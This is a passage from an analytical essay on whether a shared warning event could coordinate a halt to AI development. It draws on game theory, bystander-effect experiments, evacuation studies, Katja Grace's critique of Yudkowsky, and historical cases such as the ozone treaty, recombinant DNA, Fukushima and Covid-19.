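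Hume's example of two farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a game, has the same structure. Their corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour will have no reason to return her help once he has had it. She does not help him, he does not help her, and part of both crops rots. Neither lacks information, and she distrusts him because she knows he is rational. Demski gives another example in which common knowledge does harm. Two people each name a sum between $0 and $100, both receive the lower sum, and whoever named it gets $10 more. Players who are sure of each other's rationality undercut one another down to $0, while people who are less sure usually do better.

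Verification and enforcement change the payoffs. Suppose a lab that keeps working during an agreed pause is fined if it is caught. Its expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. With the payoffs above, this penalty determines how confident a lab must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too.

| Expected penalty for carrying on | Confidence in the rival's pause that a lab needs |
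|---|---|
| Below 8 | No level is enough |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.43 |
| Above 15 | None |

A penalty between 8 and 15 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, where shared belief matters again. Above 15, a lab would rather pause even if it were sure its rival wouldn't. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of 20 has an expected value of 10, so better inspection can replace a heavier fine or trust.

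The labs' beliefs about the danger partly determine which of these games they are in. A lab sees little to gain from continuing alone if it thinks an uncontrolled AI would ruin everyone, including its maker. It sees much more to gain if it thinks it could manage the risk and its rival could not. An alarming event could therefore matter even without creating common knowledge, by persuading a lab that winning the race is not worth much. The event would have to persuade the lab that its own systems are dangerous, because an accident it could blame on a rival's carelessness might make it more eager to get ahead. A lab that has changed its mind must still judge whether its rival has too.

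A government order requires convincing far fewer people. Morris and Shin find that coordination is much easier when the generals can be relied on to follow someone else's rule. One message is then enough, even if the generals would have hesitated if free to choose. If a government can fine or close a lab that disobeys, the lab need not agree that the danger is real or know what the other labs think. A public alarm may help officials or legislators win support for such an order, but the order does not require one.

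Orders do depend on another kind of common knowledge. According to Chwe, people support an authority partly because they expect others to support it. A company that receives an order will likewise expect courts, banks and its own staff to treat the order as binding. But in a working state this expectation already exists, so an AI accident does not have to create it.

Such an order applies only within the country's borders. If labs in another country carry on, the two governments face much the same problem as the two labs, which may be either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would have to judge whether the other would enforce a halt on its own companies, and whether inspectors could tell if it didn't. But far fewer people would have to make that judgement than if every company, researcher and citizen had to be sure of all the others.

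## Experiments and street footage on groups facing danger

The experiment behind Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms took place in a waiting room at Columbia University. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited male students to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke then puffed into the room through a small wall vent until the students had trouble seeing. The researchers watched through one-way glass and ended the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it.

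Some students waited alone, some in groups of three, and some with two actors told to look at the smoke, shrug and go on writing. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75 per cent) reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three (38 per cent). Of the ten students who sat with the actors, one reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away from their questionnaires.

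If three people each had a lone student's 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, and each decided independently, all three would stay silent with probability 0.25³, or under 2 per cent. Someone would therefore report it in about 98 per cent of groups. Someone actually did in only 38 per cent, the rate expected if each person independently had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting.

Although there were only eight groups, the result rules out a true reporting rate of 98 per cent, because at that rate the odds against five or more groups staying silent would be more than ten million to one. The result is much weaker evidence that three people together are less likely to raise the alarm than one person alone. If groups and lone students were equally likely to report, the groups would still do this badly by chance about seven times in a hundred. The LessWrong post *Bystander Apathy* nevertheless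 cites these figures for the claim that larger groups act less "not just individually, but collectively". Most later research does not support that claim.

Students who were with others were also slower to notice the smoke. Within five seconds of its appearing, 63 per cent of the lone students had noticed it, against 26 per cent of those with company. Latané and Darley suggested that people among strangers avoid looking around out of politeness. This can explain a delay of seconds, but hardly one of six minutes in a room full of smoke.

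The students who had not reported the smoke later told the researchers that they had decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog the researchers had added to simulate the city. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. The students' answers fit Yudkowsky's view that such people mistake embarrassment for doubt, but they also fit real doubt that grew as the students watched the others sit still.

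### Embarrassment, calm faces and leaving it to others

A student may stay in his chair because he fears looking foolish, or because he takes the others' calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless (pluralistic ignorance). Or he may think there is a fire but expect somebody else to report it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The difference matters for the fire-alarm argument because a public signal would relieve embarrassment and correct a misreading of other people's calm, but it would give nobody a reason to act first if one person's effort is enough.

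All three could have influenced the people in the smoke-filled room, but an experiment from the same year comes closer to isolating one. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put 72 New York University students in separate rooms with headphones and microphones, for what the students thought was a group discussion of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he became incoherent, begged for help, choked and went quiet. His voice and all the others the students heard were recordings. Some students believed that only they could hear him, some that one other person also could, and some that four others could.

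By the end of the fit, 85 per cent of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four others.

In this experiment, the students could not see whether the others were calm. Darley and Latané believed that the students worried about making fools of themselves by overreacting. But a student who left her room would meet the same assistant in the corridor however many others were listening, and none of them could see her leave. Fear of embarrassment can therefore explain why some students hesitated in every condition, but it does not easily explain why helping fell from 85 to 31 per cent, since the main difference between conditions was the number of other people who might act.

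The students who did nothing were worried about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help when time ran out. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the results contradict this. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people misjudge why they hesitate, although the hidden reason here was probably not embarrassment. One result fits less well with the idea that students left helping to others. Five students heard that the other listener was a pre-medical student who worked in emergency wards, which should have given them a good excuse to stay put, but all five went for help.

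Embarrassment could still produce the same pattern in other settings. In *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, Ng and Clifton (2026) built a mathematical model in which people fear only disapproval. If each person has a chance r of disapproving of an act of help, such as offering a seat to someone who may or may not be pregnant, the chance that at least one of N people disapproves is s = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. The helper gains 1 if everyone approves and loses x if anyone disapproves, so helping is worthwhile when (1 − s) − xs > 0, or s < 1/(1 + x).

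Experiments with money suggest that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. At that ratio, a person in the model helps only if the chance of meeting disapproval is below one third. If each onlooker has a 12% chance of disapproving, the chance that at least one will is 32% with three onlookers and 40% with four, so the typical person would help in front of three people but not four. This happens even though nobody in the model misreads anyone's calm or expects others to step in. When Ng and Clifton let people learn from experience, the effect grew stronger, because those who met with disapproval stopped helping and never found out whether the next attempt would have gone better.

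The model could account for the results of the 42 earlier studies it was compared with. But other mechanisms also make people less likely to help in larger groups, so a good fit does not show that embarrassment is the cause. The version of the model for smoke, where there is no victim who might object, also implies that a person alone will always act, but a quarter of the students who were alone at Columbia did not.

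There is better evidence that seeing other people matters. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalysed a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, correcting a small arithmetical error. In studies where bystanders knew of each other but were in separate places, victims could expect help from 89 per cent of groups and 82 per cent of lone bystanders, and the chance of help rose with group size. Larger groups brought no such gain where bystanders could see or talk to one another. Stalder warns that the two sets of studies may differ in other ways. The comparison also cannot show whether bystanders held back from embarrassment or because they mistook others' calm for a sign of safety, since people who can see others can usually be seen by them. But it suggests that adding witnesses helps less when they can see each other doing nothing.

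### How a group can help more while each member helps less

The finding about individuals has held up well. *Bystander Effect*, an overview of the research by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that people helped more often when alone than when others were present in 48 of the 56 comparisons in the 1981 review. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. In a later experiment on sharing points, described in PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect*, grateful participants gave more, but giving still fell as groups grew.

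If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Darley and Latané applied this formula to their results and calculated that, by the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of getting help was 85 per cent with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. Each person was less likely to help in a larger group, which almost exactly cancelled the advantage of having more listeners. Help also came later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50 per cent chance of getting help with one listener and no chance with five.

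Outside the laboratory, having more bystanders seems to do more good. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of the conflicts, though most individuals did not intervene. An average clip showed about 16 bystanders, fewer than four of whom stepped in. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

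The 91 per cent figure depends on a generous definition of intervention, which included making an open-handed calming gesture or comforting the victim. But the footage had no sound, so Philpot and colleagues missed anyone who only shouted at the attacker or called the police. Earlier studies that relied on police files or on observers in bars had found rates between 11 and 74 per cent. The cameras covered nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and the researchers counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends. The study also did not compare these bystanders with people who were alone, so it does not contradict the finding that individuals help less when others are present.

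The street footage undermines the popular belief that bystanders don't help, which owes much to a newspaper story. After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, the press reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing, and the story prompted Darley and Latané's research. In an extract from his 2025 book, published in Behavioral Scientist, Pinker notes that only six people witnessed parts of the attack. Two called the police, and a neighbour held Genovese until the ambulance came.

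The street may differ from the laboratory partly because danger there is easier to recognise. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect in situations that people perceived as dangerous. They suggest that people recognise such emergencies sooner and more surely, and that their alarm drives them to help. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment of Fischer's in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

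If clarity explains the difference, a sufficiently plain danger, such as an AI disaster, could move people to act without an alarm. Fischer and colleagues also mention another explanation, which is that a second person in the room could physically help against a large attacker. Someone might be willing to face him only because a companion could join in, and the situation would then resemble the assurance game between two labs. On this reading, another person's presence helps when people need each other to succeed, and a clear danger would not be enough to move a lab that expected to act alone.

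### When everyone knows that one volunteer is enough

Economists and sociologists usually explain the bystander effect with the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but each person who acts bears a burden, and a second volunteer adds no benefit. Each person would act if they were sure that nobody else would, but would prefer that someone else did.

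Suppose n merchants each stand to earn 1 unit today. The owner of the market needs help from one of them, who will lose half a day's earnings by helping. If nobody volunteers, the owner fines each merchant the full day's earnings. A merchant who volunteers ends the day with 0.5. If he waits, he ends with 1 when at least one other merchant volunteers and 0 when none does. If each of the others volunteers with probability p, he earns 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ on average by waiting.

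In the equilibrium where all the merchants behave alike, volunteering and waiting are worth the same, so (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.5. With two merchants, each volunteers half the time. With five, each does so about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 25 to 42 per cent. This bystander effect arises because each merchant hopes that someone else will volunteer, even though nobody misunderstands the situation, fears looking foolish or feels less responsible.

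Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, tested a version of this game with 80 participants in Copenhagen. In each round, one person lost a point every second, up to 20 points, unless a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Before each round, every bystander chose how long to wait before helping. The bystanders knew exactly how much help the victim needed, so they could not mistake others' calm for a sign that nothing was wrong, or hold back for fear of a false alarm.

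| Bystanders | Helped at once | Never helped | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

The first two columns of percentages are for individual bystanders. As the theory predicts, they became less willing to help as their number grew and, above all, slower to do so. Most of the change came from people who were prepared to help but waited to see whether someone else would do it first. If people in larger groups had only felt less responsible, more of them should have refused outright.

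Victims were more likely to get help when there were more bystanders, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Campos-Mercade explains this by differences between people. Around 30 per cent of the participants never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist only of such people. A model in which everyone is equally generous leaves this out. He also cites two studies of groups of up to 300 people, in which behaviour hardly changed with group size once the groups were very large.

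*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker, 2016) reports three experiments that varied what bystanders knew about each other's knowledge. Participants in groups of two or five decided whether to help a fictional person who needed at least one volunteer. As Pinker describes the study in *Behavioral Scientist*, participants imagined they were merchants in a market. Some learned from a messenger that the owner needed help, and sometimes the messenger also said what he was telling the others. In another condition, a loudspeaker announced it to everyone.

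| What a merchant knew | What he tended to do | The reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The owner needs help | Volunteer | Perhaps nobody else knows |
| The others know, but don't know that he does | Hold back | They will feel obliged to act |
| The others know that he knows, but think he is unaware of this | Volunteer | They will leave it to him |
| As above, but with one more level of knowledge on his side | Hold back | They will expect him to hold back, and so will act |
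| Everyone heard the loudspeaker | In between | Anyone might act |

Willingness to help rose and fell as the levels of knowledge increased. Merchants volunteered less often after the loudspeaker announcement than when they had only private knowledge. Group size made a clear difference only under common knowledge, which is what a fire alarm is supposed to create. Merchants in groups of five then helped less than those in pairs, which is the classic bystander effect. With private knowledge and at the intermediate levels, group size made little or no difference.

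This is a problem for the general claim that common knowledge frees people to act. Someone who knows that everybody has heard the call can reasonably hope that another person will answer it, and so may wait. But common knowledge does not always reduce helping. The merchants who held back most were those who thought the others felt obliged to act, and a loudspeaker announcement would have made them more willing to help.

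The experiment did not test Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment. The merchants risked no ridicule, the owner clearly needed help, and the participants were internet users imagining a market. A public signal could still remove the fear of looking foolish, but it would also tempt people to leave the job to others, so its effect would depend on which influence was stronger.

A loudspeaker announcement gives people a reason to hold back when someone else could act in their place, but it encourages them in an assurance game, where they need a partner to act too. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) offered people a joint venture that would pay off only if their partner also took part. More of them took the risk after a loudspeaker announcement than when a messenger had told both partners, or when each had learned of the opportunity separately.

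For this to matter outside the laboratory, people have to recognise when something has become common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked participants about pairs of characters who had learned of an event such as a car crash. When both characters had seen it in each other's presence, 63 per cent of participants judged that the characters were entitled to beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. When one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge, 23 per cent still thought so, without justification. So people are fairly good at recognising a public event, but they sometimes assume that knowledge is shared when it is not. In an emergency that needs one volunteer, this mistake could lead somebody to wait for help from people who do not know about it.

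Leaving a burning building is different from both games. Each person saves themselves by leaving, and nobody can do it for them, so a bell that removes embarrassment has no opposing effect to overcome. Latané and Darley measured whether people reported the smoke, which is a volunteer's task. So when Yudkowsky compares students who ignore smoke with people who file out at a bell, he is partly comparing two kinds of action.

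A halt to AI training needs every leading lab to join, so common knowledge should help as it helped the joint venture. But some of the steps toward a halt need only one actor. One company could publish evidence that its own system is dangerous, or one government could use its political capital to convene talks. After an alarm that everyone heard, each might reasonably wait for another to take on the burden. An official who was warned privately and told that nobody else was dealing with the matter might respond faster.

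Many other contributions lie between these two cases, because each one helps but none is enough alone. In *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game*, Panchanathan, Frankenhuis and Silk had several people decide how much money to give to the same recipient. Each gave less when there were other givers, and the recipient ended up with less than a single giver would have provided. This happened even when the givers knew what the others were doing. In a similar experiment in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, individuals gave less often when there were other givers, but the recipient ended up with more than a single giver would have provided. If many companies each fund safety research a little, it could likewise end up with more or less money than it would get from a single company.

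### From a waiting room to years of public argument

The people in these experiments gained nothing from the smoke or the seizure, whereas AI companies earn money from the work they would have to stop. No bystander study measures how strong that financial motive is. If it is strong enough, removing embarrassment would do little to make the companies stop.

The experiments also lasted only minutes. In the seizure study, nobody who had stayed put for three minutes went for help later. Public argument lasts for years, during which people can ask each other what they think, commission surveys and change their minds. It should be easier then to correct a mistaken impression that others are calm than it is among strangers who never speak. The learning process in Ng and Clifton's model gives a reason to doubt this, because people who were mocked for an early warning may not try again. But their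 model is a simulation, and is weak evidence of how long such discouragement lasts in a real profession.

The students at Columbia had no reason to suspect that the strangers beside them were hiding anything, but a lab that hears a competitor dismiss a danger knows that the competitor has a commercial reason to do so and can discount the reassurance. Pluralistic ignorance is more likely among researchers within a field, or among officials who judge the danger by how worried the experts look, than among rival labs.

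Rivalry may make people less willing to help. Barleben and O’Mahony describe a study by the psychologist Mark Levine and colleagues in which Manchester United supporters came across a fallen jogger. They helped him more often if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a Liverpool one. Other United supporters, whom the researchers had prompted to think of themselves as football fans in general, helped a man in either shirt about equally. People who feel close may even volunteer too much, according to *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*. Competing labs and governments have no such closeness, although a shared danger might create some.

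The AI labs and governments that would have to stop are also few and unequal, whereas most experiments use interchangeable strangers. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* describes an experiment in which one person could steal from the others and any of the victims could recover the money for everyone. The experiment tested whether visible differences in what people stand to gain or lose by acting make it clearer who should step forward. In AI, the obvious candidate might be the leading lab or the most powerful government. But it might also have the most to lose by stopping, so the others could agree that it should go first and still be unable to persuade it.

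The closest parallel to the smoke-filled room is probably a meeting at a single company, where a dozen employees look at a troubling but ambiguous test result and each waits for someone else to call it dangerous. They can see each other's faces, one objection would be enough to stop the discussion, and nobody wants to be wrong in front of colleagues. The company could make them less likely to wait by naming in advance one person who has to decide whether to raise the alarm.

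## What real fire alarms and past technological dangers show

Grace published the fullest reply to Yudkowsky's argument in September 2021. She disputes his assumption that a fire alarm gets people out of a building, arguing that literal fire alarms don't work in the way he describes. She also argues that societies regularly act on dangers without any single moment when everyone becomes certain together.

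### Why people leave when the bell rings

Grace starts with examples of people ignoring fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment that added a fire alarm, a participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those who sat among calm actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and many grew nervous, but they responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace also includes tweets about alarms that nobody heeded in an airport, a hospital and a university. The tweets are poor evidence of how often this happens, since few people would post about an alarm that everyone obeyed.

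Grace then asks what an alarm could make common knowledge. It can hardly be the existence of a fire, because by Yudkowsky's own account alarms rarely mean one. It is also unlikely to be some small probability of fire, because people have no shared idea of what that probability is. She finds it more realistic that everyone knows an alarm means it is time to leave. But she points out that people sometimes ignore alarms and everybody knows this, so someone who hears the bell can't be sure the others will think it reasonable to go. This is a sound objection to common knowledge in the exact sense, but a weaker one to common p-belief, because a person who thinks the others are 90 per cent likely to leave has most of the reassurance she needs.

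Grace also doubts that people who react to smoke risk as much ridicule as Yudkowsky thinks. Others who have noticed the smoke can see why someone might leave, and those who haven't noticed it have no reason to think the person is afraid. But the others may have decided that the smoke is steam, and then anyone who leaves is visibly disagreeing with them.

An alarm removes that difficulty, and Grace thinks this explains more of how alarms work than common knowledge does. If she searched the house because she smelled smoke, her friends might think her foolish, but if an alarm had gone off, she could give that as her reason. Any other reason unrelated to her own fear would also work, such as a frail mother who insisted on being taken outside. In schools and dormitories the alarm is also an order to leave, and people who stay risk trouble with the university police or the fire brigade. The noise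 is painful too, so even someone who isn't afraid has a reason to go. Her main guess, though, is that alarms help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, for example because they are asleep. She says the fire statistics she had seen left her confused about this.

Most of these mechanisms are a matter of degree. A piece of evidence can make it slightly easier for one person to speak up, without reaching any threshold or changing what everyone knows about everyone else. In 2021 Grace thought that people worried about AI already had such evidence, because they could point to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model of the time, instead of their own unease.

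The explanation from authority leaves open how the people who give the order overcome their own fear of looking foolish. Grace suggests that they, or someone above them, wrote the rule long before and far from any smoke, when caution did not look like panic.

She is not sure that fear of seeming afraid is the main obstacle. She would find it about as hard to do conspicuous things that show no fear, such as wearing a cape in public or getting up from a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. If people hold back because they don't want to stand out, making fear respectable would only partly help, and one companion willing to stand out with them might help as much as a fire alarm.

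### What happens in real evacuations

Fire researchers have found, as Grace would expect, that people can take some time to move after they hear an alarm. Sime (1992), in *Human Behaviour in Fires Summary Report*, describes three years of research for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. In one experiment his team sounded an alarm during lectures in two theatres at Portsmouth Polytechnic and filmed 137 students leaving. On average the students took about 32 seconds to start moving and another 15 to get out. Interviews showed that most had assumed it was a drill, and would have assumed the same in a real fire without further information.

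So the students left without a shared belief that there was a fire. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, because the bell worked although it was weak evidence of a fire. It also fits Grace's, because both lecturers had instructions to ask the students to leave. A year earlier, in the same theatres, the last students had taken about three minutes to get out, roughly twice as long. The lecturers had no such instructions then, but one of them told everybody to leave by the fire exit, and his theatre was as slow as the other. Sime did not think he could explain the difference with certainty.

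In *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, Van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues (2021) analysed 126 videos of real emergencies, including fires, shootings and storms, and noted whether most of the people in view in each were slow to leave.

| Kind of warning | Delay when present | Delay when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff telling people what to do | 20% | 42% |
| Alarm sounding | 49% | 28% |

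The link between alarms and delay does not show that alarms slow people down. People delayed less when they could see a threat, and those who heard an alarm may often have had nothing to see. Once van der Wal and colleagues accounted for visible threats and other warnings, the link was no longer statistically significant. Staff guidance still cut the odds of delay by about two-thirds.

People also respond much faster with an alarm than without one. Using an earlier review of drills and fires, van der Wal and colleagues calculated that people took 28 minutes to respond when there was no alarm, 1.7 minutes when there was an alarm sound, and less than a minute when there was a recorded or spoken message. The buildings and incidents differed, so the alarm may not account for the whole gap. But a gap this large fits Grace's guess that alarms mainly tell people something they did not know.

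People who already know that something is wrong seem to respond more to words than to an alarm sound. In an experiment reported in *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, a bus stopped in a tunnel and smoke surrounded it. When a siren sounded, all the passengers became alarmed, but none got up. The first nine left only after a recorded voice announced a fire and told them to go to the nearest exit. The passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment, which may have made them more willing to wait for instructions.

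Passive companions also influence people in real fires. Canter (1996), in *An Overview of Behaviour in Fires*, drew on interviews and police statements from four fires in public buildings. He found that people in groups looked to one another to confirm or deny the danger and often played it down, which he thought might be partly because they didn't want to "lose face". This gives Yudkowsky some support from outside the laboratory, although Canter inferred the motive. Families with an obvious head tended to follow that person instead. The public relied on staff, and junior staff relied on senior staff, so everyone could lose time when the most senior person hesitated.

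People in authority can also teach others the wrong response. Canter describes a fire in an American nursing home, after which researchers questioned 22 people. Fourteen had not been convinced there was a fire, and one had closed his door to shut out the bell. Sixteen went down the central stairs, towards the fire, although some had emergency exits within feet of their rooms. Staff had sent some of them that way. Normally, anyone who used the other stairs set off an alarm and received a severe reprimand.

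People also respond less to alarms that go off often. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* lists fatigue from drills and false alarms among the reasons people don't respond to a bell, along with not hearing it or not recognising what it is.

People's own judgement of the danger can still matter. Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, reviewed research on the evacuation of the World Trade Center in 2001. In one survey of 1,444 survivors from the towers, 70 per cent said they left because they thought the situation was dangerous. But in another study, of 803 people, those who had sensed danger did not leave any sooner. Both studies relied on survivors' memories.

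### The Woolworths fire in Manchester

Grace mentions a fire in which people may have died because they were embarrassed to leave. On 8 May 1979 ten people died at the Woolworths department store in Manchester, and one explanation is that diners in the restaurant would not leave before paying their bills. She says she is unsure how well supported this explanation is, and the records give good reason to doubt it.

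Foster, who investigated the fire for the store's insurers, writes in *Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979* that a contractor on a ladder saw flames among stored furniture at 13.25. Within about two minutes, a layer of smoke two metres deep hung below the ceiling across the whole floor, including the restaurant, which people were already evacuating. Nine customers, who had probably been trying to get out, collapsed and died very close to a fire-escape staircase, and an employee died nearby.

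Similar stories about unpaid bills and unfinished meals come from other fires. The diners who queued to pay in Canter's witness statements were at Henderson's, a Liverpool store that burned in 1960, where another customer banged her stick on the floor and demanded to see the manager. The Woolworths Museum's *Carelessness, complacency ... catastrophe* describes a woman at the Colchester branch in 1973 who insisted on finishing the pot of tea she had paid for. At Manchester, one shopper whom Canter quotes shouted "FIRE" when she saw the smoke, but another shopper saw smoke and a small flame, took it for a chip pan and went on chatting. A telephone operator heard a man shout, thought he had said there was a fight on the second floor, and carried on working.

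The store's warnings failed as well. Sime, who traced the movements of 132 people in the building, found that staff learned of the fire late and communicated poorly with each other and the public. The Woolworths Museum reports that the alarm did not sound in the staff areas and that, because of a mix-up, nobody on the staff called the fire brigade. Some exits were locked, though the inquiry found that this did not directly contribute to the deaths. Burning furniture foam gave off a gas that could kill in one breath. Late warning and a very fast fire explain these deaths better than embarrassment does.

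The government's response to the fire bears on Grace's other claim. Investigators never agreed on what had started the fire, and the coroner called the cause a mystery. The Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, nevertheless accepted the official report's recommendations a year later, as Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, shows. The government acted without an agreed account of the cause, but regulations against highly flammable furniture did not follow until 1988, nine years after the fire.

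### How concern builds without an alarm

Grace thinks people usually respond to danger by gradually exchanging impressions. Someone asks, sounding mildly curious, whether anyone else can smell something. Somebody else thinks it might be smoke, and a third person gets up to look. Each reply raises or lowers the group's concern. She recalls standing in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. Her colleagues joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and looked it up on her phone. She thinks they were joking to test how worried the others were, and that concern fell when people answered with more jokes.

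The first person to leave stakes their reputation on the fire being real, which makes leaving less embarrassing for the next person. Later, those outside may form a group whose members approve of one another and care little about mockery from those still indoors. This is close to Granovetter's model of a crowd whose members have different thresholds for joining in, except that the people in Grace's account can also talk to one another.

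A survey that Canter describes gives her some support. Between 1977 and 1980, British fire brigades handed questionnaires to people at fires, mostly minor ones in homes, and 578 replied. Of those, 240 became sure there was a fire by investigating, and 146 because someone told them. Only 22 said an alarm first caught their attention, but few British homes had smoke alarms then.

Critics of Grace's essay agreed that natural alarms are rare, but argued that this is a problem because building shared signals takes effort, and where nobody has built them, people coordinate badly until the harm arrives. Their main example was Covid-19, which Grace had listed among the dangers that people took seriously without an alarm, along with ozone depletion, recombinant DNA and others. She gave each only a few sentences, however, and based her remarks on ozone on a quick look at Wikipedia.

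### Ozone and recombinant DNA: action before anyone was hurt

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory. Grace considers that finding the nearest thing to an alarm in this case. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did much the same. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

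A better candidate for an alarm came in May 1985, when British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned drastically each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The ozone hole probably hastened the treaty, but governments had already agreed on a framework convention two months before the discovery was reported, and scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole when the protocol was signed. Later amendments required a full phase-out, which ended nearly all production in industrial countries by 1996, 22 years after the first warning.

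The treaty's design made up for some of the missing certainty. It would take effect only once at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to fear cutting its use almost alone. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. American manufacturers, already facing limits at home, had publicly backed international limits in 1986, partly because these would bind their European competitors too.

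The recombinant DNA case fits Grace's description even more closely, because no event set it off. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who heard of the plan from Berg's student, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Others raised similar concerns at a conference in 1973. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including inventors of the new technique for joining DNA, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, all scientists complied.

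The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and most of the scientists agreed to resume under graded safety rules. Some had opposed restrictions throughout. James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued at Asilomar for lifting them. The scientists therefore stopped without agreeing on the danger, let alone having common knowledge of it. But they stopped only some experiments, for about seven months, and did so before there was an industry to protect. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded in 1976.

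### Fukushima and Covid-19: disasters that everyone could see

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and people around the world watched explosions at the plant on television. The plant's operator had a warning in 2008, when its own engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but it did not act on the figure in time.

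Germany suspended its seven oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In June its parliament voted to close all seventeen by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. No single decision stopped Japan's reactors. They closed one by one for routine inspections and did not restart, and by May 2012 none was running, though some have since returned to service. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half. France continued its nuclear program, and American regulators licensed two new reactors in February 2012.

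All these governments knew about the Fukushima accident and knew that the others knew. They differed in what they already wanted, how much they depended on nuclear power, and how much their voters objected to it. Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s and a 2002 law to phase out its reactors. Angela Merkel's government had weakened that law only months before the accident. The accident revealed little about German reactors, but it gave a prepared opposition its opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a minor AI disaster having a similar effect.

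Covid-19 is the hardest of the four cases for Grace. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness, and the police reprimanded him for it. China locked Wuhan down on 23 January 2020. A week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, which is roughly the closest thing global health has to an official fire alarm. Italy locked down nationally 39 days after that declaration, and Britain after 53. Infections were doubling every three days in parts of Europe that March, and at that rate each week of delay multiplies them about fivefold.

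Yet by early April governments had asked or ordered roughly half the world's people to stay at home, at enormous expense. Experts and citizens still disagreed about the danger, and Grace doubts they ever reached near-universal agreement. Concern built too slowly to prevent the disaster, as her critics say, but it led to action without a moment of shared certainty. Many European governments acted only when they saw their own hospitals or Italy's filling up.

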